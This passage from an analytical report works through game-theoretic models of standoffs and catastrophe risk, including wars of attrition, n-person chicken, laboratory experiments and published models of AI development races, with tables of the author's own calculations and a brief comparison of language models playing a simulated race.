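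Releasing players from their commitments reduces the risk of catastrophe more when strategic players already yield as much as they can. In the chicken example, halving the share of committed players from 5% to 2.5% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 72% to 36% in a group of fifty, but only from 24.7% to 23.9% in a group of ten. In the smaller group, strategic players race more when they expect fewer committed rivals, which offsets most of the benefit.

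## Adding time to the game

In the games so far, players choose once, all at the same moment. In most real standoffs, they can wait to see what the others do. A household whose power has failed can give the neighbours ten minutes before it calls the company itself. Economists call this a *war of attrition*, a game in which players wait for someone else to yield and lose something by waiting. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1974 to model fights between animals.

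Suppose again that one yielder is enough to end the standoff, that yielding costs c, and that ending the standoff is worth v to each player. Players discount the future at a rate r, which in this section does not stand for resolve. If r is 0.05 a year, a benefit loses about 5% of its value for each year of delay.

A player who waits a little longer saves c if a rival yields in the meantime, but it also puts off the v − c that it could have had now. If its rivals together yield at a rate λ, waiting gains λc per unit of time and loses r(v − c). The two are equal when the rivals' rate is

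b = r(v − c)/c

We call b the player's *indifference rate*. If r is 0.05 and yielding costs half the benefit, b is 0.05, so the player waits as long as its rivals yield at more than 5% a year. If yielding costs a tenth of the benefit, b is 0.45, and the player waits only if they yield at more than 45% a year.

### What players learn from silence

When costs are private, this rule makes players yield in order of cost. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, studied this case with players who look alike to each other. The player with the lowest cost has the highest indifference rate, so that player yields first and the others never have to. In the one-shot volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, several players may yield when only one needs to, or none may yield.

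Each player has a planned date for yielding, which is later the higher its cost. If the date for a cost of 0.3 passes in silence, everyone learns that nobody's cost is 0.3 or less. To find the dates, set the rate at which a player's n − 1 rivals yield equal to its indifference rate. With v = 1 and costs equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a player with cost c waits for

T(c) = [(n − 1)/r] × [c/(1 − c) + ln(1 − c)]

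With two players and r = 0.05, a player with a cost of 0.1 waits six weeks, one with a cost of 0.5 waits six years, and one with a cost of 0.9 waits 134 years. With ten players, every wait is nine times as long.

An observer should therefore expect a standoff that has already lasted a long time to continue for longer than one that has just begun. When the two-player game begins, each player might be facing someone who would yield within days. After six years in which neither has yielded, each knows that the other's cost is more than half the benefit, and the other's rate of yielding has fallen to 5% a year.

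Each player waits longer in a larger group, but the group's lowest cost is likely to be lower. The table shows which effect is stronger in this example (own arithmetic).

| Players | Average lowest cost | Share of the benefit lost to delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |

These losses are the same at any discount rate, because more patient players wait longer.

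As the group grows, the share of the benefit lost to delay tends to the lowest possible cost divided by v. In *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, Li (2023) traces this result to Bliss and Nalebuff, whose best-known case has a lowest cost of zero and so no loss in the limit. In the one-shot game, the same fraction was the chance that nobody yields in a very large group. Given time, somebody almost certainly yields, but the players lose that fraction of the benefit by waiting. If the lowest possible cost is a fifth of v and r is 0.05, a very large group waits five years on average and loses 20% of the benefit.

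Real players may be able to reconsider only at intervals, such as monthly meetings. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) solves this version. The cut-off cost rises toward v after each round in which nobody acts, so the group eventually succeeds if anyone's cost is below v. Adding players makes each one more reluctant to act in each round but leaves no type worse off. More frequent meetings also make players more reluctant in each round, because they lose less by waiting for the next one.

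### When several players must yield

In n-person chicken, all but one of the players must yield. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer analyzed contests of this kind in *The Generalized War of Attrition* (1999), and Levin's *Wars of Attrition* (2004) works through their solution. Players compete for a limited number of prizes and pay a running cost while they compete. Each player knows only its own valuation of a prize. The contest ends when there are as many players left as prizes.

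How the game unfolds depends on the costs players bear after they quit. If they bear none, the players with the lowest values quit almost at once, until only one more exit is needed. Wang (2022) explains why in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*. Suppose two more exits are needed and a player plans to quit after a short time ε. The cost of staying until then is proportional to ε. But the player wins in that time only if two rivals quit, and the chance of that is proportional to ε², which is far smaller, so the player should quit now.

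If players who quit must keep bearing the full costs until the contest ends, quitting early saves them nothing. Each player then keeps the same quitting date no matter how many others have left.

The difference is large when there are many players. Suppose there is one prize, each player's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and competing costs 1 per unit of time. With three players, the contest lasts 0.25 on average if players stop paying when they quit and 0.33 if they keep paying. With ten players, the averages are 0.41 and 1.11 (my calculations from Levin's formulas).

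So it matters again whether players who yield escape the harm. If they do, a crowded race should shrink to two players almost immediately. If the danger still threatens everyone, the race should stay crowded for longer, because this is closer to the case where players keep incurring costs after they yield. This is only an analogy, because the players in Bulow and Klemperer's model incur a steady cost and never face a catastrophe.

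A standoff can also become permanent. In Battaglini and Palfrey's model, where a project needs several volunteers, each volunteer bears the cost immediately but benefits only if enough others follow. After some rounds in which nobody volunteers, the remaining players may conclude that the others' costs are too high for the project to succeed. Nobody volunteers after that, even if enough players have costs below v. An early volunteer makes this less likely because the group then needs one fewer volunteer.

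In this model, whether a very large group can succeed depends on how fast the required number of volunteers grows with the group's size, n. If it grows more slowly than n^(2/3), there is an equilibrium with nearly immediate success, but if it grows faster, every equilibrium fails. Growth at exactly that rate would, for example, raise the requirement from 100 volunteers in a group of 1,000 to 10,000 in a group of a million. A pause that needed a fixed share of a growing industry would fail, because the required number would grow in proportion to n.

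### How a small chance of commitment settles who yields

If everyone knows everyone's costs, a war of attrition has too many equilibria. In some, one player yields at once because it expects the others to hold out, and any player can be the one who yields. In another, players quit at random times, and the player who values the prize less is more likely to win. In Levin's example, two players fight over a prize worth 5 to one and 10 to the other, and the player who values it at 5 wins two times in three. Each player has to quit at the rate that keeps the other willing to stay, so the player whose rival values the prize more quits more slowly.

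Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) showed that a small chance of commitment leaves only one equilibrium. Suppose each of two players has a 5% chance of being committed to never yielding. A strategic player can't be certain to yield at a known later date, because if it held out past that date, its rival would conclude that it was committed and give in. Strategic players therefore imitate committed ones and yield at random times.

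Strategic players can't hold out for ever. Suppose a player has a 5% chance of being committed at the start and yields at a rate of 5% a year. If it is still holding out, the chance that it is committed rises to 14% after 20 years, 37% after 40 and 100% after 60, when every strategic type would have yielded. Both players must reach that point at the same moment, because a strategic player has no reason to keep waiting for a rival who is certain never to yield.

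This requirement determines who yields first. Suppose yielding costs A a quarter of the benefit and B half of it, with r = 0.05. A's indifference rate is then 0.15 and B's is 0.05, so B must yield at 15% a year to keep A willing to wait, and A must yield at 5% a year to keep B willing. At these rates B runs out of strategic types in 20 years, while A would take 60. They can run out at the same time only if A yields at the start with probability 86%.

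The player with the lower cost now usually yields. Oddly, this effect is stronger when commitment is rarer. If each player has a 1% chance of being committed, A yields at once with 95% probability. That probability approaches 100% as the chance of commitment shrinks towards zero, but at exactly zero almost any outcome is again consistent with the theory.

### Active and passive players

Kambe extends this argument to any number of players with known costs, each of whom may be unable to yield. With two players, both must yield at some rate until the end, but with three or more, some can wait while others yield. A player is *active* while it yields at a positive rate, *passive* while it waits for its turn, and finished once all its strategic types would have yielded.

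For each active player, the rates of the other active players must add up to its own indifference rate. With m active players there are m such conditions. Adding them up counts each player's rate m − 1 times, so

combined rate of yielding = (sum of the active players' indifference rates)/(m − 1)

A player's own rate is this combined rate minus its indifference rate.

Suppose yielding costs A, B and C 25%, 29% and 36% of the benefit, and each has a 5% chance of being committed. With r = 0.05, their indifference rates are 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09. Kambe's formulas then give the following path (own arithmetic):

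- At the start, A yields at once with a probability of 70%.
- If A doesn't, A and B are active for the next 6.7 years and yield at a combined 27% a year. C needs only 9% a year to be willing to wait, so it stays passive.
- C then becomes active, and the combined rate falls to 18% a year. It falls because A and B slow down by more than C adds.

If A's cost were only 10% of the benefit, its indifference rate would be 0.45. The three could not all be active together, because that requires A's rate to be below the sum of the other two, which is 0.21. Instead, only A and B are active at first, and A gives in within 20 months unless it is committed. If A has not given in by then, the others know that it is committed, and C takes A's place opposite B.

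Kambe proves in Proposition 1 that the path is always unique and has this general form. At most one player yields at the start, and at least two are active afterwards. The combined rate never rises. Players with higher indifference rates finish no later than players with lower ones, and when one finishes before the end, a passive player must become active. The proof works backwards from the moment the last strategic types have yielded.

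Proposition 2 assumes that players with higher indifference rates are no more likely to be committed than the others. Under this assumption, only the player with the highest indifference rate may yield at the start, and it does so with positive probability unless another player has both the same rate and the same chance of being committed. Without the assumption, B would tend to yield first if it were much less likely to be committed than anyone else, even though its cost is higher.

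### When an extra player speeds things up

Each extra player gives the others someone else to wait for, but adding a player can still make immediate yielding more likely. In the example, A yields immediately with a probability of 70%, but without C that probability would be 45%.

Kambe's Proposition 3 shows that this holds whenever the newcomer has the lowest indifference rate, A has strictly the highest, and all the players finish at the same time. The newcomer takes over part of the yielding near the end, so A slows from 12% to 3% a year and B from 15% to 6%. A's yielding rate falls by a larger proportion, so A has to make up for it by yielding more often at the start.

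Outside those conditions, the effect can be in either direction. In the table, A's cost stays at a quarter of the benefit while the rest of the group varies (own calculations, with r = 0.05 and a 5% chance that each player is committed).

| Costs of yielding, as a share of the benefit | Chance that someone yields at once |
|---|---|
| 25%, 50% | 86% |
| 25%, 50%, 50% | 95% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 0% |
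| 25%, 36% | 70% |
| 25%, 36%, 62.5% | 83% |
| 25%, 36%, 62.5%, 62.5% | 70% |

When a second player with a cost of 50% joins, A yields at once unless it is committed. The other two would yield to each other at only 10% a year, which is too slow for A to gain by waiting. But if the newcomer has the same low cost as A, nobody yields at once, because each low-cost player hopes the other will. Together they yield at 30% a year, so the wait is short.

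The last three rows use a case that Kambe describes. When the first player with a cost of 62.5% joins, B can delay some of its yielding until A has finished. This shortens the stage in which A and B face each other from 20 years to 13. A has less time to yield gradually, so it is more likely to yield at the start. When another such player joins, the two newcomers can wait for each other after A and B have finished. The first stage then lasts 20 years again, and the chance of immediate yielding drops back to 70%.

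It never falls below the chance with A and B alone, if players with higher indifference rates are no more likely to be committed. That is Proposition 4. Writing z for each player's chance of being committed, the minimum is

1 − z_A × z_B^(−b_B/b_A)

For costs of 25% and 36%, this gives the 70% in the table. If A's chance of being committed is tiny and its indifference rate is strictly the highest, the minimum is close to 100%.

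Waiting works worst when the players are identical, because no one stands out as the player to yield first. Kambe compares open waiting with a formal procedure in which everyone knows that one player has the final say. With ten identical players, a cost of half the benefit v and a 5% chance that each player is committed, waiting is worth at most 5v to the group. Giving one player the final say is worth 9v, because that player yields at once unless it is committed. When the players differ enough for A to yield immediately, open waiting does better, because the others can still yield if A turns out to be committed.

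When a player yields also depends on what its rivals believe about it. Li lets each player's value for the outcome be private and vary continuously, and finds a similar pattern of active and passive players. Of two players who care equally about the outcome, the one whom others believe to care more yields sooner. The others expect that player to act, so they wait longer. This makes waiting less attractive for that player and gives players a reason to look unconcerned.

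### A disaster that can strike while everyone waits

In these models, delay only postpones a benefit. We can add the risk of disaster by assuming that, until somebody yields, disaster strikes at a constant *hazard rate* h, the chance per unit of time that it happens given that it hasn't happened yet. Disaster ends the game and leaves every player with nothing. This extension of Kambe's model is this report's own, not a published result.

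A player who waits now stands to lose v − c to disaster, at a rate h, as well as suffering the usual loss from delay. Its indifference rate becomes

b = (r + h)(v − c)/c

The danger works like extra discounting, so the rest of the solution carries over with r + h in place of r. For n identical players, the combined rate of yielding is nb/(n − 1). If committed players are rare, the chance that disaster comes before anyone yields is about

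h/[h + nb/(n − 1)]

This example uses r = 0.05, h = 0.10 and a cost of half the benefit, so b = 0.15. The last column replaces the known cost with private costs uniformly distributed from 0 to v.

| Players | Combined rate of yielding per year, cost known | Chance of disaster, cost known | Chance of disaster, costs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.06 |

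As in the one-shot volunteer's dilemma, extra players increase the danger when costs are known and reduce it when costs are hidden and might be close to zero. Similarly, Wang proves that in a game with known costs and no disaster, the average standoff gets longer as the number of players rises, if the players' average strength, suitably measured, stays the same.

Players respond to a greater hazard by yielding sooner, so the chance of disaster rises much less than the hazard does. With two players and a known cost, raising the hazard tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10, raises the chance of disaster from 8% to 25%. Another tenfold increase raises it only to 32%. Committed players hardly matter here unless they are common. Even if each of the two players has a 20% chance of being committed, the chance of disaster rises only from 25% to 26%.

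If players don't discount the future, the chance of disaster no longer depends on the hazard. It is 33% with two players, 40% with three and 47% with ten, slightly more than in the one-shot game with the same costs. Being able to watch and react therefore doesn't make players safer by itself. The risk is lower in the table because players are impatient for the benefit.

The formula assumes that everyone knows the hazard, h. If players instead think it is equally likely to be 0.10 or zero, ten quiet years lower their estimate of the chance that it is above zero from 50% to 27%. They then become less willing to yield, although the actual hazard has not changed.

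It also matters that the disaster hits everyone. Wang studies a game in which chance can knock out individual players and so end the contest in the others' favour. If being knocked out is no worse than losing, players become less willing to yield, because each hopes that luck will remove a rival. Players can't hope for this when the disaster hits everyone.

### Choosing how much risk to run

In brinkmanship, the players control the danger. Schelling described it as a threat that leaves something to chance, in which neither side would start a nuclear war on purpose but either can take steps that make an accidental one more likely. Robert Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) models two states that take turns choosing whether to back down or raise the risk, each unsure of the other's resolve.

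A single step shows how resolve limits the risk a player will take. Suppose a player takes a step with a chance k of disaster. If they both survive it, the rival backs down with probability y. If the rival holds firm, the player backs down itself and gains nothing. The step is worth taking if

k/(1 − k) ≤ y × resolve

If the rival backs down half the time, a player with a resolve of 0.1 will accept at most a 4.8% chance of disaster, and one with a resolve of 0.5 will accept up to 20%. A rival who sees a player take a 15% risk can infer that the player's resolve is at least 0.35. In a war of attrition, the rival could learn this much only by seeing the player hold out for a long time.

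Speeding up the danger doesn't always help the player who does it. Without discounting, doubling the hazard in the waiting game halves the time players are prepared to wait and leaves the chance of disaster unchanged, because each side is choosing how much total risk to bear. Taking risks in large steps can change the outcome, because a rival who would have accepted a little more danger may not accept a lot more.

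Much less is known about brinkmanship with more than two players. Li notes that some models add a third party, including one Powell published in 2017, but the contest is still between two sides. The games above suggest that when only one player has to yield, a player who raises the risk would put pressure on all the others at once, but each could still leave it to someone else to give way. When all but one must yield, the pressure would have to work on even the most resolute rival.

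The total risk also grows with the number of players who take a step. If two players each take a step with a 4.8% chance of disaster, the total risk is 9%. If ten players do, it is 39%, although each may have judged its own step acceptable.

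## Checking the predictions against experiments

In the volunteer's dilemma, the threshold equilibrium predicts that people with low costs will yield and people with high costs will race, that the cut-off will fall as the group grows, and that hiding the costs will change how often people yield. Healy and Pate (2018), in *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, tested all three predictions with 144 students in California.

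The students played 24 rounds in groups of two or six, with new partners every round. Everyone in a group got $1 if at least one member yielded and nothing if nobody did. Yielding cost a student either 20 cents or 60 cents, with equal probability. Before choosing, half the students knew the costs drawn in their group, and the rest knew only their own. The students earned about $20 on average.

With two players and hidden costs, a rival who yields only when its cost is low will race half the time. A player who relies on that rival to yield loses 50 cents on average, so it should yield if doing so costs 20 cents but not if it costs 60. With six players, the cut-off falls from 50 cents to 20, so low-cost players should randomize between yielding and racing.

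| Costs hidden | Predicted to yield | Yielded |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, cost of 20 cents | 100% | 78% |
| Pairs, cost of 60 cents | 0% | 36% |
| Groups of six, cost of 20 cents | 55% | 60% |
| Groups of six, cost of 60 cents | 0% | 11% |

Students yielded much more often when the cost of yielding was low, and less often in the larger group at either cost, which fits a cut-off that falls as the group grows. But few students can have used a strict cut-off. Of the 72 who played in pairs, only ten never yielded at the higher cost. Since 36 of the 72 had hidden costs, at most ten of those 36 (28%) followed the predicted strategy in every round.

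The 55% prediction wrongly assumes that each rival's cost was drawn separately. The computer assigned costs in blocks of three, so the six students in a group either all had the same cost or were split three and three. A low-cost student who knew this could be sure that at least two others also had low costs and, by my calculation, should have yielded only 42% of the time. But the printed instructions describe each student's cost as a coin flip, so 55% is probably the fairer benchmark.

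Hiding the costs raised the overall rate of yielding from 37.5% to 46.5%, but groups failed slightly more often.

| Nobody yields | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, costs visible | 10% | 18.5% |
| Pairs, costs hidden | 25% | 21% |
| Groups of six, costs visible | 21% | 14% |
| Groups of six, costs hidden | 30% | 19% |

When paired students could see which of them had the lower cost, the low-cost student yielded 92% of the time and the other 16%. This is close to the sensible equilibrium, in which only the low-cost player yields, and far from the odd mixed equilibrium, in which the low-cost player yields 40% of the time and the high-cost player 80%. With hidden costs, students couldn't use costs to settle who would yield, so the extra yielding was often redundant.

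The theory's predictions were least accurate for group size. It predicted that groups of six would fail more often than pairs, but they failed less often, whether or not costs were hidden. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* reports that other experiments support the prediction that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but typically not the prediction that larger groups fail more often.

### What noisy choice explains

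These results make more sense if people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't. In a standard model of noisy choice, a player who expects to gain g by yielding does so with probability

1/(1 + e^(−g/μ))

where μ is the amount of noise. If μ is 20 cents, a student who expects to gain 20 cents by yielding does so 73% of the time, and one who expects to lose 20 cents still yields 27% of the time. In equilibrium, players also allow for the noise in their rivals' choices.

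That value of μ fits the pairs with hidden costs well. In the model, low-cost students yield 78% of the time and high-cost students 32%. Without further fitting, the model predicts 47% and 11% in groups of six, which is close to the observed rate for high-cost students but too low for low-cost students. It also gets the group-size effect right. The chance that nobody yields falls from 20% in pairs to 18% in groups of six (own arithmetic), because even people who should race occasionally yield, and a larger group has more of them.

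Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, use this kind of noise to explain why large groups failed less often than predicted in their own experiment. They attribute the noise to influences on each choice that the experimenter doesn't observe. For example, a student might enjoy helping, or resent having done it last time. The student may still be using a strict cut-off, but applying it to a total cost that includes such feelings. A μ of 20 cents is equivalent to adding a hidden cost with a standard deviation of 36 cents, nearly as large as the 40-cent gap between the two costs in the experiment.

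Goeree and colleagues found large lasting differences between people, as distinct from noise that changes from round to round, so they also estimated an equilibrium model with a distribution of propensities to volunteer. Such a distribution helps explain Healy and Pate's data. In groups of six, high-cost students yielded about 12% of the time. If they had all shared that propensity, about 20% would never have yielded in the dozen or so rounds when their cost was high, but 36% never did. A spread of propensities with the same average and a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points would produce that 36% (own arithmetic).

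To predict how often a particular rival will race, a modeler needs to know the lasting differences between players. Momentary noise matters just as much for the chance of disaster in a single round with strangers, and its effect depends on the catastrophe rule. In the volunteer's dilemma, one player who yields by mistake saves everyone. In n-person chicken, a player who races by mistake 5% of the time is as dangerous as one with a 5% chance of being committed to racing, so the others can't offset such mistakes in a large enough group.

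### Workers who volunteer when others do

A player in the volunteer's dilemma should yield less when it expects others to yield. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, found the opposite in a field experiment with more than 2,000 workers in an online labor market. Workers who believed that their co-workers were volunteering tended to volunteer more, even when this was very inefficient. Team size had no effect on volunteering, although the paper's theory predicted one. The workers did respond to the chance to free-ride, and they regarded volunteering as costly. Further experiments showed that the importance of the task influenced these results.

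If people ignore group size in the volunteer's dilemma, the chance that nobody yields falls sharply as players join. For example, if each player yields 30% of the time, that chance is 49% in a pair but only 3% in a group of ten.

The same habit would make catastrophe much more likely in n-person chicken. If ten players each raced 38% of the time, as two players should when resolve is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chance of catastrophe would be 94% instead of the 23% that the theory predicts for ten. The theory's reassuring results for large groups therefore depend on players adjusting to the size of the group, which the students did and the workers did not.

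### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play rival companies developing a technology. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. In each round, a player chose either Safe, to move forward one step, or Unsafe, to move forward 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds.

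In each round, two players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

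The table shows the average total for a player who makes the same choice in every round against a rival who does the same (own arithmetic). It also shows the share of people's choices that were Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Rival always Safe: Safe earns | Rival always Safe: Unsafe earns | Rival always Unsafe: Safe earns | Rival always Unsafe: Unsafe earns | Unsafe choices observed |
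|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

This game differs from chicken with private costs because everyone knows the payoffs and a setback harms only the player who suffers it. At the two higher risk levels, a player who must pick one action for the whole race does best to match the rival, as in a stag hunt. Players can also switch actions during the race, which makes the incentives less clear. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player can win by choosing Unsafe in one round out of nine, and earns about 99 points on average even at the highest risk level. At that level, choosing Safe once against a rival who always plays Unsafe earns about 17, because the player comes second and can't suffer a setback.

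Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but people did not. People did choose Unsafe more often at 10%, but that group took part later than the others and had a different mix of nationalities (69% were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% level). The difference is no longer statistically significant in an analysis of later rounds that controls for such characteristics.

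The strongest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Copying makes sense in a stag hunt, but in chicken, a player has reason to hold back when a rival is reckless.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. But in the same regression, if a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han also describe the analysis behind the claim as exploratory and caution against reading its associations as causes.

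The experiment is still useful to anyone who needs a distribution of resolve, because it shows that the spread of risk attitudes in a gambling test is a poor substitute for the spread of resolve in a race. Before the race, each participant took a standard test of risk attitudes, choosing one of six gambles that ranged from a sure payment to a risky bet with a higher average payoff. The choices varied widely but did not predict who would play Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reanalyzes the data, reports a correlation of −0.015 between gamble choice and Unsafe play.

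Individual rates of Unsafe play in the race varied widely too, covering nearly the whole range from never to always at every risk level. Some of that spread must come from the rivals each person happened to meet, so it probably overstates the lasting differences between people.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* also had seven language models play the two-player race, each against itself, and compared the first five rounds with the human data.

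| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Most models played in a narrow range of styles, while people's play covered all eleven patterns identified in the analysis. Sixty runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for sixty people with different levels of resolve. A researcher can't easily create the missing variety with prompts, because the result would then reflect the mix of instructions the researcher chose. Telling a model that it was running a company for a risk-taking executive instead of a cautious one raised its Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

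It is also unclear how well models follow the game. In an audit, another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

Only language models played the versions with more than two players. Two of OpenAI's small models completed 180 races with three, four or five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with group size, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

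The payoffs also changed with group size. In each round the companies divide a fixed benefit of 4 points in proportion to their speed, and each Safe company pays a cost of 1. When everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 point with two players, 0.33 with three and −0.2 with five. Because the incentive to be Safe changes with each added company, the experiment can't isolate the effect of group size, and *Humans Are More Diverse* doesn't claim that it does.

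### What a direct test would need

None of the experiments described above tests n-person chicken with hidden resolve. A direct test would offer each subject a prize for racing alone, drawn each round from a range that everyone knows, and tell only that subject its size. If more than one subject raced, everyone in the group, including those who had yielded, would lose a fixed sum from a starting balance. A subject's resolve would be their prize divided by that sum.

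The economist Thomas Palfrey and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal did something similar with the cost of contributing to a public good. Their subjects held tokens with private values and decided whether to give them up for the group. With a range of values, researchers can see where each subject switches between keeping a token and giving it up, which is hard to see with only two possible costs.

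Experimenters should give some seats to computer players that always race, and tell subjects how likely this is but not which seats are affected. The closest existing evidence comes from Hillenbrand and Winter's experiment on groups of uncertain size. Healy and Pate report that its subjects volunteered more when they didn't know how many others could volunteer. An absent player affects the rest in the same way as one who never yields, so this result fits the prediction that strategic players compensate for committed ones, at least in the volunteer's dilemma.

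An experiment would have to vary group size while keeping the prizes and losses the same. If resolve is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, I calculate that the theory predicts the following.

| Players | No computer players: subjects who race | No computer players: catastrophe | 20% computer players: subjects who race | 20% computer players: catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 15% | 28% | 18% |
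| 5 | 17% | 21% | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 23% | 0% | 62% |

Some of these predictions can be tested with far fewer observations than others. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, an experiment would need more than 600 groups of each size to tell a 15% catastrophe rate from a 21% one. Fewer than 70 decisions at each size would be enough to show whether individuals race less in groups of five than in pairs. Testing the predicted jump from 23% to 62% would take about 20 groups of ten with computer players and as many without. These sample sizes apply when observations are independent, so an experiment in which the same people play many rounds would need more.

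## Using published models of AI races with hidden information

In most published models of AI races, the hidden information is something other than resolve. In some, a developer doesn't know how capable its rivals are. In others, it doesn't know whether a rival has stopped or ever will. Whether openness makes the race safer depends on which of these facts it reveals.

### Not knowing how capable a rival is

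*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each state has a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, so a weak state can catch up by choosing less safety. The state with the higher performance wins and uses the technology. If the winner's safety level is s, it causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and the disaster hits both states. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the two states.

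The better performer doesn't always win. How much a lead counts depends on the race's *decisiveness*, m:

chance that A wins = e^(m × A's performance) / [e^(m × A's performance) + e^(m × B's performance)]

With a lead of 0.1, A wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. Decisiveness is low when researchers are still searching for a method that works, and high when they are developing a new version of an existing technology.

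The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is the extreme case, in which the better performer always wins. They found that when rivalry is strong, the race can be more dangerous if teams know each other's capability than if they know only their own. The table gives the chance of disaster in this model for two teams with an enmity of 0.9 (own arithmetic).

| Highest possible capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
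|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so when the winner has cut corners, both teams were usually weak. Teams that know both capabilities cut corners if the two are close, even when both teams are strong. As capability varies more widely, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so public information about capability becomes more dangerous than private information.

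Emery-Xu and colleagues show that luck can reverse this ranking. In their simulation, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous only if decisiveness is above about 6. Two states that know they are equal choose a safety level of 2/(mη), where m is decisiveness and η is enmity, or 1 if that is lower (own derivation). At an enmity of 0.9, that is 0.04 when m is 50, 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.74 when m is 3. When decisiveness is low, chance settles most of the race and cutting corners gains a state little. States that know they are close respond to this more strongly than states that have to guess. At any level of decisiveness, states that don't know even their own capability never run a greater risk than states that know only their own.

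Anyone reusing the paper should check its formula for when public information is the more dangerous kind in the extreme case. The printed condition contains (η + 1)³, which puts the switch at μ = 2.84 when enmity is 0.9. Solving the model directly puts it at about 1.44.

The paper's historical cases show how beliefs about a rival can speed up a programme. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and it led President Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed satellite project. But the paper has only one case for each combination of gap size (large or small) and information type (public or private),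 which is too few to test the model. Building missiles faster also does not necessarily make each one less safe.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman let the number of teams vary too. The next table applies their assumptions with an enmity of 0.9 (own arithmetic).

| Teams | μ = 1, each knows only its own | μ = 1, all known | μ = 10, each knows only its own | μ = 10, all known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 63% | 1.2% | 9% |
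| 5 | 82% | 81% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 3.5% | 35% |

When all capabilities are known, only the gap between the best two teams matters, and it shrinks as teams join. When capabilities are hidden and vary widely, extra teams can reduce the danger, and here five teams are safer than two. The danger rises again with ten teams, because each team has more rivals to beat and cuts more corners at any given capability. So more teams mean more danger in three of the four columns, but not consistently in the fourth.

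All these figures assume that only the winner's safety affects the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser contribute to the risk, as it might if both sides run dangerous tests during the race. Each state then bears the whole performance loss from its own caution but has less influence on the overall risk. If neither state knows its capability, μ is 1.44, and the better performer always wins, then counting the loser's safety as much as the winner's raises the risk from 20% to 56% (own arithmetic).

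### When a rival may never stop

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* is the closest of these models to the problem of committed non-yielders. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop and cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is advancing, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike, at a hazard rate that depends on the more advanced firm's technology. The danger ends once both have stopped, so a firm that stops first remains exposed while its rival continues.

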